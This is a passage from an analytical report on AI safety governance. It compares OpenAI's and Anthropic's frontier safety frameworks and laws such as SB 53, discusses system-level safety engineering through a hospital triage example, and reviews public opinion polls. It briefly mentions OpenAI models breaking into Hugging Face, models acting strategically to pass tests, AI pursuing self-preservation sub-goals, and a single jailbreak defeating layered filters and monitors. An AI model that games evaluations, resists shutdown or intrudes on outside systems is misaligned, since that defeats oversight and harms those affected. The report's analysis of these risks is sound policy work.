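The companies differ on whether to have a threshold for cyberattacks. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, so a finding like OpenAI's about Astra would not by itself trigger anything in Anthropic's policy.

Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety promises depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors are safe and has not yet matched their safety. If a careless rival is close behind, neither promise applies, although Anthropic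 says it would still strongly consider a delay.

### How OpenAI fits its policy to the law

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy two sets of rules. It is both the published framework that SB 53 requires in California and the public summary of the safety framework that signatories of the Code must have in the EU. OpenAI also uses one type of report on each model to meet both sets of reporting duties. An American company in the OpenAI group is responsible for compliance in California, and an Irish one for compliance in the EU.

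OpenAI's legal document uses Europe's term "systemic risk" to cover California's "catastrophic risk" as well. Its definition includes California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The company's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar for "severe harm": thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A disaster that killed 200 people would therefore count as a systemic risk under the legal document but fall below the framework's threshold for severe harm.

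The law also changed which risks OpenAI has to write about. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework to handle it through other policies. The Code requires companies to address harmful manipulation, so OpenAI had to cover the subject again in its legal document. OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The document sets three capability tiers each for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. The top cyber tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, which suggests that OpenAI reused its existing thresholds and added text for risks that had none.

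The document also bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels until the company has added sufficient safeguards. OpenAI does not put a number on "acceptable", but it commits to documenting its reasons, as the Code requires. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps its scaling policy for the most extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence, and deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

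### Two critical studies

SaferAI, a research organisation, compared companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the process. Each score ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and vague wording such as "we may consider" scored less than a firm promise.

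Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18% and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall did not depend on unsolved science. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and almost none had a process for finding kinds of danger not already on its list. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

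The scores are based on published documents, so a careful company that publishes little will do badly. A company also gets credit for having a threshold, even one too high to be useful. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The benchmark came from earlier work led by one of the same researchers. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, put Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta, whereas Meta scored slightly higher in this study. The exact ranking is therefore less reliable than the finding that all twelve documents leave the important decisions open.

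Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined one policy clause by clause. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do, and sorted clauses by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, allow or refuse an action. They also compared OpenAI's priorities with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk. They concluded that the framework:

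- requests evaluation of a small minority of risks and demands evaluation of none
- encourages the release of models with "Medium" capability for severe harm
- allows the chief executive to release more dangerous models, especially if rivals do so

The third conclusion has the best support. Under the framework, the chief executive can act without the Safety Advisory Group, and the group cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision, but OpenAI's board had already tried and failed to remove the chief executive in 2023. The claim about encouragement is weaker. OpenAI dropped the "Medium" label because it had played no part in the company's decisions, and declining to require extra safeguards is not the same as encouraging a release. Coggins and colleagues also base their first conclusion partly on the framework being "nothing more than a PDF file", but many binding contracts are also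 just PDF files, and what matters is whether anyone can enforce the text.

The companies do not appear to have answered either study directly, but their policies contain replies to the main criticisms. Anthropic has found lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future models, and prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe. OpenAI presents its framework as one part of a larger "safety stack". Coggins and colleagues themselves note that OpenAI tested two models, o3 and o4-mini, for bias, false statements and deception, although its framework required none of these tests. These replies explain why a company would want discretion, but they don't help outsiders judge whether it has used that discretion well.

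### What has changed since the studies

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, which makes OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk enforceable in principle. The criticism that OpenAI guarantees nothing is therefore partly out of date. But to enforce the promise, the attorney general would have to prove that OpenAI broke a rule whose key term OpenAI defines.

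Anthropic's policy became less binding in one respect and more open in others. Anthropic described the version that SaferAI scored, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces that commitment to the original policy, under which Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the commitment with plans for itself and separate recommendations for the industry. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

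In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a report on its overall risk every three to six months and commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, can demand an external review of a risk report. Both the trust and the board must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing. SaferAI gives higher scores for outside scrutiny and lower scores for discretion, so the rewrite could have raised or lowered Anthropic's score.

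Stelling and colleagues had warned that outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sensible revision from a retreat. In an early example, Anthropic completed a round of tests in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). The explanation is reasonable, and the company disclosed the lapse itself, but a company that simply found the rule inconvenient would give the same explanation.

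Events in November 2026 showed how much still depends on the company's choice. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and doubling the pace of progress is one way to meet it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. It based the finding on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy requires such a delay only in the two competitive situations described above, and Amodei presented the company's recent measures as voluntary. Anthropic was apparently more cautious than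 its rules required, and those rules would not stop it from ending the pause early.

### Whether AI experts know the safety research

The companies' claim to know best assumes that people who are good at building AI also understand its dangers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested part of this assumption by surveying 111 AI experts. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

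Many respondents did not know basic ideas from safety research. Some 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the field better worried more. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

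Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, which also supported Field's work. The survey included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, three of which warned about advanced technology. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the idea that information alone would change minds, because the reading took only five minutes.

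Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people invited took part, and those with strong views on AI risk may have been the most likely to reply. The industry group had only about 18 people, and Field did not separate staff of frontier developers from other engineers. The survey is good reason not to treat skill in machine learning as proof of knowledge about safety, but it cannot show how much the specialists who write and apply the companies' frameworks know.

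## What safety engineers say is missing

While AI companies that follow a frontier safety framework judge a model, engineers who design aircraft, railways, medical devices and industrial plants judge a system, meaning the machine together with the people around it, the place where it runs and the job it does. An electric motor is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody fits it into a desk fan or a lift. Safety engineers see language models in much the same way, so they consider the statement that a model "is safe" incomplete.

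### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) named the two approaches in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. *Upstream safety* concerns a model before anyone has chosen a use for it, for example whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. *Downstream safety* concerns a system in the setting where people use it.

Their example is one robot that could work in a care home or a factory. Factory workers are trained adults who know where the stop button is and can keep behind a painted line. Care home residents may be frail or confused, and may grab the robot for balance. A bump that bruises a worker could break a resident's hip. Even stopping suddenly, usually the safe response in a factory, could cause a fall if someone is leaning on the robot. The robot and its software may be identical in both places, so testing the software alone could not show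 where the robot is safe to use.

Some manufacturers already work this way. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots, recalls in *Built for the Real World* that it first had to answer "safe for what? For where? And for whom?" It chose factories, then studied the guidelines and workflows that apply there.

### Hazard analysis

Engineers search for what could go wrong through hazard analysis. One influential method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control and not only as broken parts. Suppose a hospital wants an assistant for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. A language model reads the nurse's notes and the patient's vital signs and suggests one of five urgency levels, and the nurse decides. The analysis might go like this:

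1. Define the system and its use. The assistant advises nurses about adults who arrive at one emergency department. Children are outside its scope.
2. Name the losses to prevent, such as a death in the waiting room, and the hazards that lead to them. *Under-triage* gives a very ill patient too low a level and delays treatment. *Over-triage* gives a mild case too high a level and takes staff and beds from others.
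3. Take each action of the system and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA prompts the engineer to consider an action that is missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or short. The assistant might suggest nothing because the network is down, suggest too low a level, suggest a level before anyone has measured blood pressure, or leave an old level on the screen while the patient gets worse.
4. Trace the causes, including human ones. A nurse who has seen 200 good suggestions may stop checking them.
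5. Turn each hazard into a requirement. The software must show no level until it has the vital signs, and must remove a level after a set time unless someone takes new readings.
6. Check that the finished system meets the requirements, and repeat the analysis after any change. A new version of the underlying model counts as a change, even if the hospital did not ask for it.

Only one of the four failures in step 3, the level that is too low, is clearly a model error. A developer that tested only the model could miss the other three. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, likewise recommends considering the whole system before focusing on the AI component.

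This work is slow, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies cost as the main obstacle to wider use of STPA. It describes a tool that uses language models to do part of the analysis. The researchers then ran STPA on the tool itself and found hazards such as a report being emailed while errors remain unresolved, or a tampered system description steering the analysis.

### A safety case for the triage assistant

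The hospital would use the results to write a safety case. Its main claim might be that, in this department and with a nurse deciding every case, the assistant leads to no more serious harm than nurses working without it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only under stated constraints. The hospital's claim is of the second kind, so it would no longer apply if the assistant worked alone at night.

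The argument is that under-triage harms a patient only if the assistant suggests too low a level of urgency and the nurse accepts it. The hospital therefore needs evidence about both the assistant's suggestions and the nurses' responses, and about whether the results hold for all its patients. Over-triage would need a similar argument about delays to other patients.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weak point |
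|---|---|---|
| The assistant rarely rates an emergency too low | Tests on past patients whose correct level doctors have agreed | Records may lack the correct level |
| Nurses catch the dangerous errors that remain | Simulations, then a supervised trial | Busy nurses may defer to the screen, and small trials miss rare errors |
| Both claims hold for all groups of patients and after updates | Results for each group, repeated after every change | Few emergencies in small groups; the developer controls the model |

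Researchers have mostly studied accuracy, and their results vary widely. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* reports that agreement between language models and human raters in earlier studies ranged from 0.125 to 0.899, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 written cases in 16 variations each. It rated 52% of true emergencies too low and, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, 65% of non-urgent cases too high. The hospital could not simply adopt these figures, or even a perfect score, because the consumer tool has no nurse checking its answers and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

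Researchers have tested newer models in much the same way. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, gave six systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, 50 written cases. A written case already contains the important facts, whereas a nurse has to get them from someone who is frightened or barely conscious. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that such curated cases could never expose the failures that matter, and that autonomous triage needs evidence of safe behaviour under realistic uncertainty. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, came closer to real conditions by using data from 39,375 patients, but their study was retrospective, so the models' answers could not affect anyone's care.

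Real records have gaps too. The University of York helped develop DAISY, a robot that collects patients' symptoms and vital signs for triage. The records available to the team did not contain the triage assessments it needed to train the system and test whether its answers were right.

The case is weakest on whether nurses catch the models' errors. The hospital's main claim depends on the nurse, but the tests on written cases and old records measured the models alone. Only a large trial in a working department could provide the missing evidence. Building Better Healthcare's *Scarborough Hospital unveils DAISY, the AI robot triage system* (2025) describes a six-month pilot, which enrolled 156 patients according to the registry entry for *DAISY*. Even if a trial of that size produced no dangerous errors, it would rule out only error rates above about one in 50, with 95% confidence.

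One participant in the University of York's research wanted to know that DAISY "does not miss anything". No trial could show that, and human triage would not meet that standard either, since even trained nurses may misclassify a substantial minority of patients. The hospital's claim therefore compares DAISY with nurses.

### Why developers start with the model

Frontier developers reply that this method needs a defined use, which a general-purpose model does not have. A hospital can describe how it will use a triage assistant, but the developer sells the same model to schools, banks, programmers and millions of other people who can ask it anything. Developers also cannot rely on users to analyse hazards when some of them want help with a weapon. Safeguards in or around the model also protect the customers of small firms without a safety engineer.

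Some dangers also arise before a model has any customers. METR argued in January 2025 that testing a model shortly before release is inadequate, because risk begins earlier, during development and internal use (recounted in Singhal, 2026, *The Conscience Fallacy*). Thieves could steal a model's weights before anyone outside the company has used it. Engineers at a hospital or factory could not have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face.

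This reply shows that downstream analysis cannot be enough, but it does not show that upstream analysis is. A company can accept the whole reply and still have no evidence about the triage assistant.

### The engineers' answer

Component makers in older industries also sell parts without knowing every use. The functional safety standard for road vehicles lets a supplier develop a part for cars not yet designed. The supplier writes down its assumptions about how the part will be used, and the carmaker must check that they hold. An AI developer could tell the hospital which uses it has tested, which errors to expect and when the model will change.

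Engineers can also start from losses instead of uses. Singhal points to a method by Young and Leveson that identifies the losses people find unacceptable, then works out the constraints that would prevent them. A list of these losses is much shorter than a list of everything people might do with a chatbot. The method also works before release, because a laboratory is a system too, with staff, networks and test environments. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the developers' view on timing, but engineers could fairly add that the test environment failed as well as the models.

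In the same paper, published in November 2026, Singhal, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, also argues that what companies call safety is really security. Guide 51 measures safety against the risk society tolerates, while a security team enforces a policy the system's owner wrote. Safety covers the whole system, including foreseeable misuse, whereas security often protects the boundary of one component. Singhal compares a gun locked in a cabinet, which is secure, with a society where people do not shoot each other, which is safe because of its laws, training and norms.

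The "conscience" in the title is the judgement that developers train into a model, partly through written principles, so that it refuses harmful requests. The fallacy is believing that a system is safe because its most visible component has a conscience. A model has only the information it is given, so it cannot establish a user's real purpose or what other software will do with its answer. Singhal also objects to the phrase "went rogue" and recommends that incident reports record who decided what, because people chose the data, the principles and the limits.

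Singhal concedes that companies already consider deployment and that a model's capabilities are a reasonable place to start. The remaining objection is that developers set their own limits and judge their own safeguards. That objection is fair, but it is separate from the complaint about examining only the model, because a regulator could set thresholds for a bare model and a hospital could write a self-serving safety case for a complete system. Singhal also leaves open whether the companies' measures work, so the paper criticizes what they call safety but does not show that their models are dangerous.

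McDermid and colleagues are more conciliatory and look for ways to combine the two approaches. One engineering idea that could help developers is *common-mode failure*, in which a single cause defeats several protections at once. Suppose a model's training, an input filter and an output monitor each miss one dangerous request in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss only one in a million. But if they share a weakness, a single jailbreak may defeat them all, and the combined miss rate could be close to one in 100. Developers' knowledge of a model's limits could in turn help engineers assess systems such as a crewless ship whose voyage plans come from a language model. *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts* (Hawkins and McDermid, 2026) proposes a single safety case that covers ethics, the whole system and the AI component.

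### What carries over from other industries

In October 2023, before the first international AI safety summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, looked for lessons in medicine, transport, food, finance and energy. Its paper *Mission critical* (2023) found "no perfect analogue for AI" but matched many of AI's harms to existing remedies. Drug makers must supply evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale, which addresses products that fail. Banks must check who their customers are, which addresses misuse. Anthropic similarly vets the users it exempts from its biological filters. Nuclear sites must limit workers' exposure to radiation, which addresses harm during production.

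The institute also found that none of these industries relied on companies regulating themselves. Their methods depend on officials who can read and challenge a safety case. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, for example, had about 1,270 staff and spent roughly £140 million a year, while the government had given its new AI taskforce a one-off £100 million for 18 months.

Careful Industries, a British research studio, reached a more cautious conclusion for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds engineering safety research. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Safety Paradox*, reviewed 333 sources and found a growing stock of usable assurance methods for AI in infrastructure. They expect engineered systems to be a good place to develop better ones, because buyers there already demand more scrutiny than buyers of consumer software. But they judge that general-purpose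 AI is likely to create risks beyond what current methods can handle, for several reasons:

- There is often little or no record of what went into the training data, so a buyer cannot trace a fault to its source as an airline can trace a cracked bolt.
- Models invent facts, and their errors can be hard to reproduce.
- Some models can behave strategically to pass a test. A pressure valve does not act differently when an inspector is present. Volkswagen's diesel cars did, but only because people had programmed them to.
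- Some harms build up slowly or fall on people who get none of the benefit, which makes ordinary comparisons of cost and benefit unsuitable.

The review took 20 days of searching and drew on newsletters and social media posts as well as academic papers. It gives a useful overview of the problems but does not test whether any particular method fails. In a companion paper, *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026), Coldicutt and colleagues suggest using purchasing power to demand information from suppliers, and investigating narrow AI that may be easier to assure. The hospital could follow that advice by buying a small model that only does triage. This model would have far fewer behaviours to test, though it might be worse than the general model at interpreting a nurse's hurried notes.

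Experience in older industries also shows that a safety case can miss a serious danger. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for more than 30 years. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites the review in its discussion of safety cases for frontier AI.

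## What the public wants from AI safety

Under Guide 51, tolerable risk depends on society's values, and opinion polls are the most direct evidence of those values. Many of the best recent polls come from the United States. They show that most people want companies to develop AI more slowly and outsiders to test it. Most also want protection for jobs, children and personal data.

People can reasonably want independent inspection of AI without knowing how it works, just as an airline passenger who cannot explain a jet engine can insist that someone other than the airline inspects it. A few AI companies decide which risks to take and collect much of the profit, while other people may lose work or find that their child has come to depend on a chatbot. Most of those people never agreed to this, and they cannot fully opt out, because an employer or a fraudster can use AI on someone who has never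 used a chatbot.

### How worried people are

Small changes in wording can greatly change poll results, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys that asked for a general view of AI in different ways. Pessimists outnumbered optimists in all five. Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Of these, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally concerned and excited. Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults in March and asked whether AI would do more harm or more good. More harm was expected by 55% and more good by 34%, so the share of optimists was nearly four times as high with Quinnipiac's question as with Pew's.

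Roser left out polls of volunteers who sign up online, because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew got 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question.

The share of Americans who are "more concerned" about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, around the time ChatGPT became widely known, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, although the models have improved enormously. But on a different question, the share who told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

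The most quoted result of 2026 comes from Quinnipiac, which asked in September, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Some 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes from this that most Americans believe there is such a risk, which is fair only if "risk" includes very small chances. Because the question says "could potentially", someone who thinks extinction would be terrible but is extremely unlikely could still answer "somewhat concerned". That view may be common, since *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which the public considered catastrophic AI risks unlikely.

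Attitudes also vary by region. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a similar pattern, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful. Even so, Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Eurobarometer poll in which over 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots at work positively, while 84% wanted them managed carefully. American polls are therefore a poor guide to what people elsewhere would tolerate, and a single worldwide limit on risk would suit some publics better than others.

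### Slower development

In a poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, ran the poll from 24 to 28 September 2026. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

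Other pollsters got similar results with different questions. The poll in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* asked about the use of AI rather than its development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) includes a "not sure" answer, which 16% chose. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) reports the results by party.

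| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, registered voters, January | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, adults, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, adults, 29 May–1 June | 59% to 71%, depending on party | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, adults, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Pew's "not sure" option seems to have lowered the shares of people answering "about right" and "too slow" but barely changed the share answering "too fast". The comparison is rough because Pew and AP-NORC surveyed different panels seven months apart.

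Most people who want slower AI development do not want it to stop. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave respondents four options for American AI companies. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference for slowing over stopping. Yet when the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about an immediate pause until safety is proven, just under two-thirds were in favour. The institute has campaigned for a pause, but the question format alone could explain much of the gap, since people who prefer a slowdown may well accept a pause when offered nothing milder.

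Few voters accept competition with China as a reason to develop AI quickly, though it is the usual argument and one President Trump has given for not slowing down. In a December 2025 poll described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), 80% preferred careful development to manage risks, and 20% preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half thought the same about competing with China.

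### Outside checks

The public does not want to give AI companies much of the discretion they ask for. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans would require developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Only 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 45% had none. In a Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test systems for safety, and 16% would let each company write its own rules, which is largely how frontier safety frameworks work.

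People agree much less about who should do the checking. In the same Gallup survey, 54% wanted the government to write the rules and 53% wanted companies to write a shared set, so some people evidently chose both. The Future of Life Institute found that people most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies to decide how advanced AI develops, with technology companies fourth. But 63% of voters in the Fox News poll doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, and 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle it well. A politician could therefore win broad support for outside oversight but lose much of it after proposing a specific overseer.

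### Jobs, children and personal data

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. Many people share his worry. Nearly 8 in 10 adults in the Bentley-Gallup survey expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, and 6% expected it to increase them. Fewer feel threatened personally. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

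People worry about AI's effect on relationships about as much as its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the US, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which 60% were concerned about relationships and 57% about jobs. Among parents, 52% worried that their child might befriend an AI, and 69% that their child might form a romantic relationship with one. Many people also worry about privacy. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), majorities expected AI to put their personal information at risk.

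In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The public's idea of AI safety therefore includes both the catastrophes that the companies' frameworks address and harms that those frameworks leave out.

Job losses show how far apart the definitions are. Neither Guide 51's definition of harm nor California's definition of catastrophic risk covers unemployment, so a model could cause no harm under either definition and still put Theusch out of work. Safety officials could reasonably answer that unemployment is a matter for labour and tax policy. That would settle which department should act, but it would not make the loss more acceptable to the worker.

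### How experts and the public differ

Pew compared experts with the public in a 2025 report, based on 2024 surveys of more than 5,000 adults and more than 1,000 people who had published on AI, all in the US. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports that the experts were significantly more optimistic about AI, particularly in medical care, education and the economy. Loakman and Lin ran their own survey in 2025, mostly of Europeans. They compared 76 practitioners from universities and industry with 212 members of the public, after excluding practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI as low.

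| Answer | Practitioners | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society today is negative | 46% | 83% |
| Its effect in future will be negative | 51% | 77% |
| None of the listed areas of life gains on balance | 21% | 56% |
| Companies should not train on copyrighted work without consent | 64% | 90% |
| Companies should be free to do so | 31% | 4% |

The groups ranked AI's harms in a similar order, and damage to the reliability of information came out worst overall. They disagreed more about the benefits. Practitioners were roughly two to four times as likely as the public to see gains in research, healthcare, education, entertainment and creative work. A person who expects no benefit from AI has no reason to accept any of its dangers, so the two groups could agree on how likely a harm is and still disagree about whether to tolerate it.

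Majorities of both groups agreed that companies need consent to train AI on copyrighted work. This is the survey's clearest evidence that the public objects to companies taking things without asking, although it concerns people's work, not their physical safety.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so their public respondents were volunteers, and 30% of them worked in technology outside AI. Of the public respondents, 83% thought AI's present effect was negative, a far higher share than in any of the random American samples. Pew's standing panel, which Loakman and Lin criticize, was recruited randomly and is therefore a much better basis for describing the public than volunteers from Reddit. Both studies found that experts were more optimistic than the public, and that finding is more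 reliable than the size of the gap.

### Why they differ

Loakman and Lin recommend that the public become better informed about AI, which implies that ignorance explains part of the gap. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) offers some support for this. In that survey, 62% of people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all Americans. But people who dislike AI also have a reason to avoid it. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026), however, shows that Americans became more likely to see AI as a risk between 2020 and 2026, even as they learned more about it.

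Using AI may not teach people much about it either. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), a Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults who were not randomly sampled, concluded that use raises confidence considerably faster than knowledge. Loakman and Lin found that technology workers' answers did not differ significantly from those of the rest of the public, which is further evidence that ignorance alone does not explain the public's views. In Field's survey of AI experts, those who knew more about safety research worried more.

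Exposure to harm explains some differences within the public. Trippenbach and colleagues found that women and people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned than average about AI's negative effects. Nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 29, who have their careers ahead of them, told Gallup and Bentley that AI does more harm than good. But in the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing work to AI, and their jobs seem unlikely to differ enough for exposure to explain the whole gap.

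Practitioners may also be more hopeful because they earn their living from AI. Loakman and Lin suggest this possible conflict of interest to explain why practitioners were much more willing to allow training on copyrighted work, since easy access to data can speed up research and careers. They do not present this as a finding, and 46% of practitioners still thought AI's present effect was negative.

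Distrust is a better-supported explanation of what people want, though not of how the gap arose. In the five-country survey, 42% thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that wealthier people tend to trust institutions more and to be more optimistic about AI. They suggest that people who feel the system has failed them see AI as part of that system. Such distrust would explain why so many prefer independent testing to company promises. But the evidence is a correlation, and a bad opinion of AI could equally cause distrust of the companies that make it.

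Psychologists offer another explanation, which could hold even if the public were well informed. In the 1980s, Paul Slovic's research on hazards such as nuclear power found that people judged a hazard riskier, and wanted it regulated more strictly, when it inspired dread and lay beyond their control. Experts' judgements followed expected deaths more closely. AI fits this description well, and people in Trippenbach and colleagues' research described technological change as something that happens to them. But that research did not compare AI risks people had chosen with those others had imposed, so the argument that dread shapes public attitudes to AI rests mainly on the analogy with older hazards.

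### Whether the answers are shallow

A sceptic could object that people form these opinions on the spot when polled and would drop them as soon as the question changed. AI does rank low when people list society's problems. In the five-country survey, it came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested how well different worries move people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to do something such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

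This result supports part of the objection. The danger that concerned 73% of Americans in September 2026 had been the least persuasive reason to act eleven months earlier. Opinion may have shifted in between, but Trippenbach and colleagues cite earlier polls in which about 60% were already concerned about losing control of AI. More probably, many people say they are concerned about extinction when a pollster asks, but give it little thought otherwise. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to engage with dangers that nobody has experienced. Their result is more credible because they take existential risk seriously themselves and had reason to hope for the opposite.

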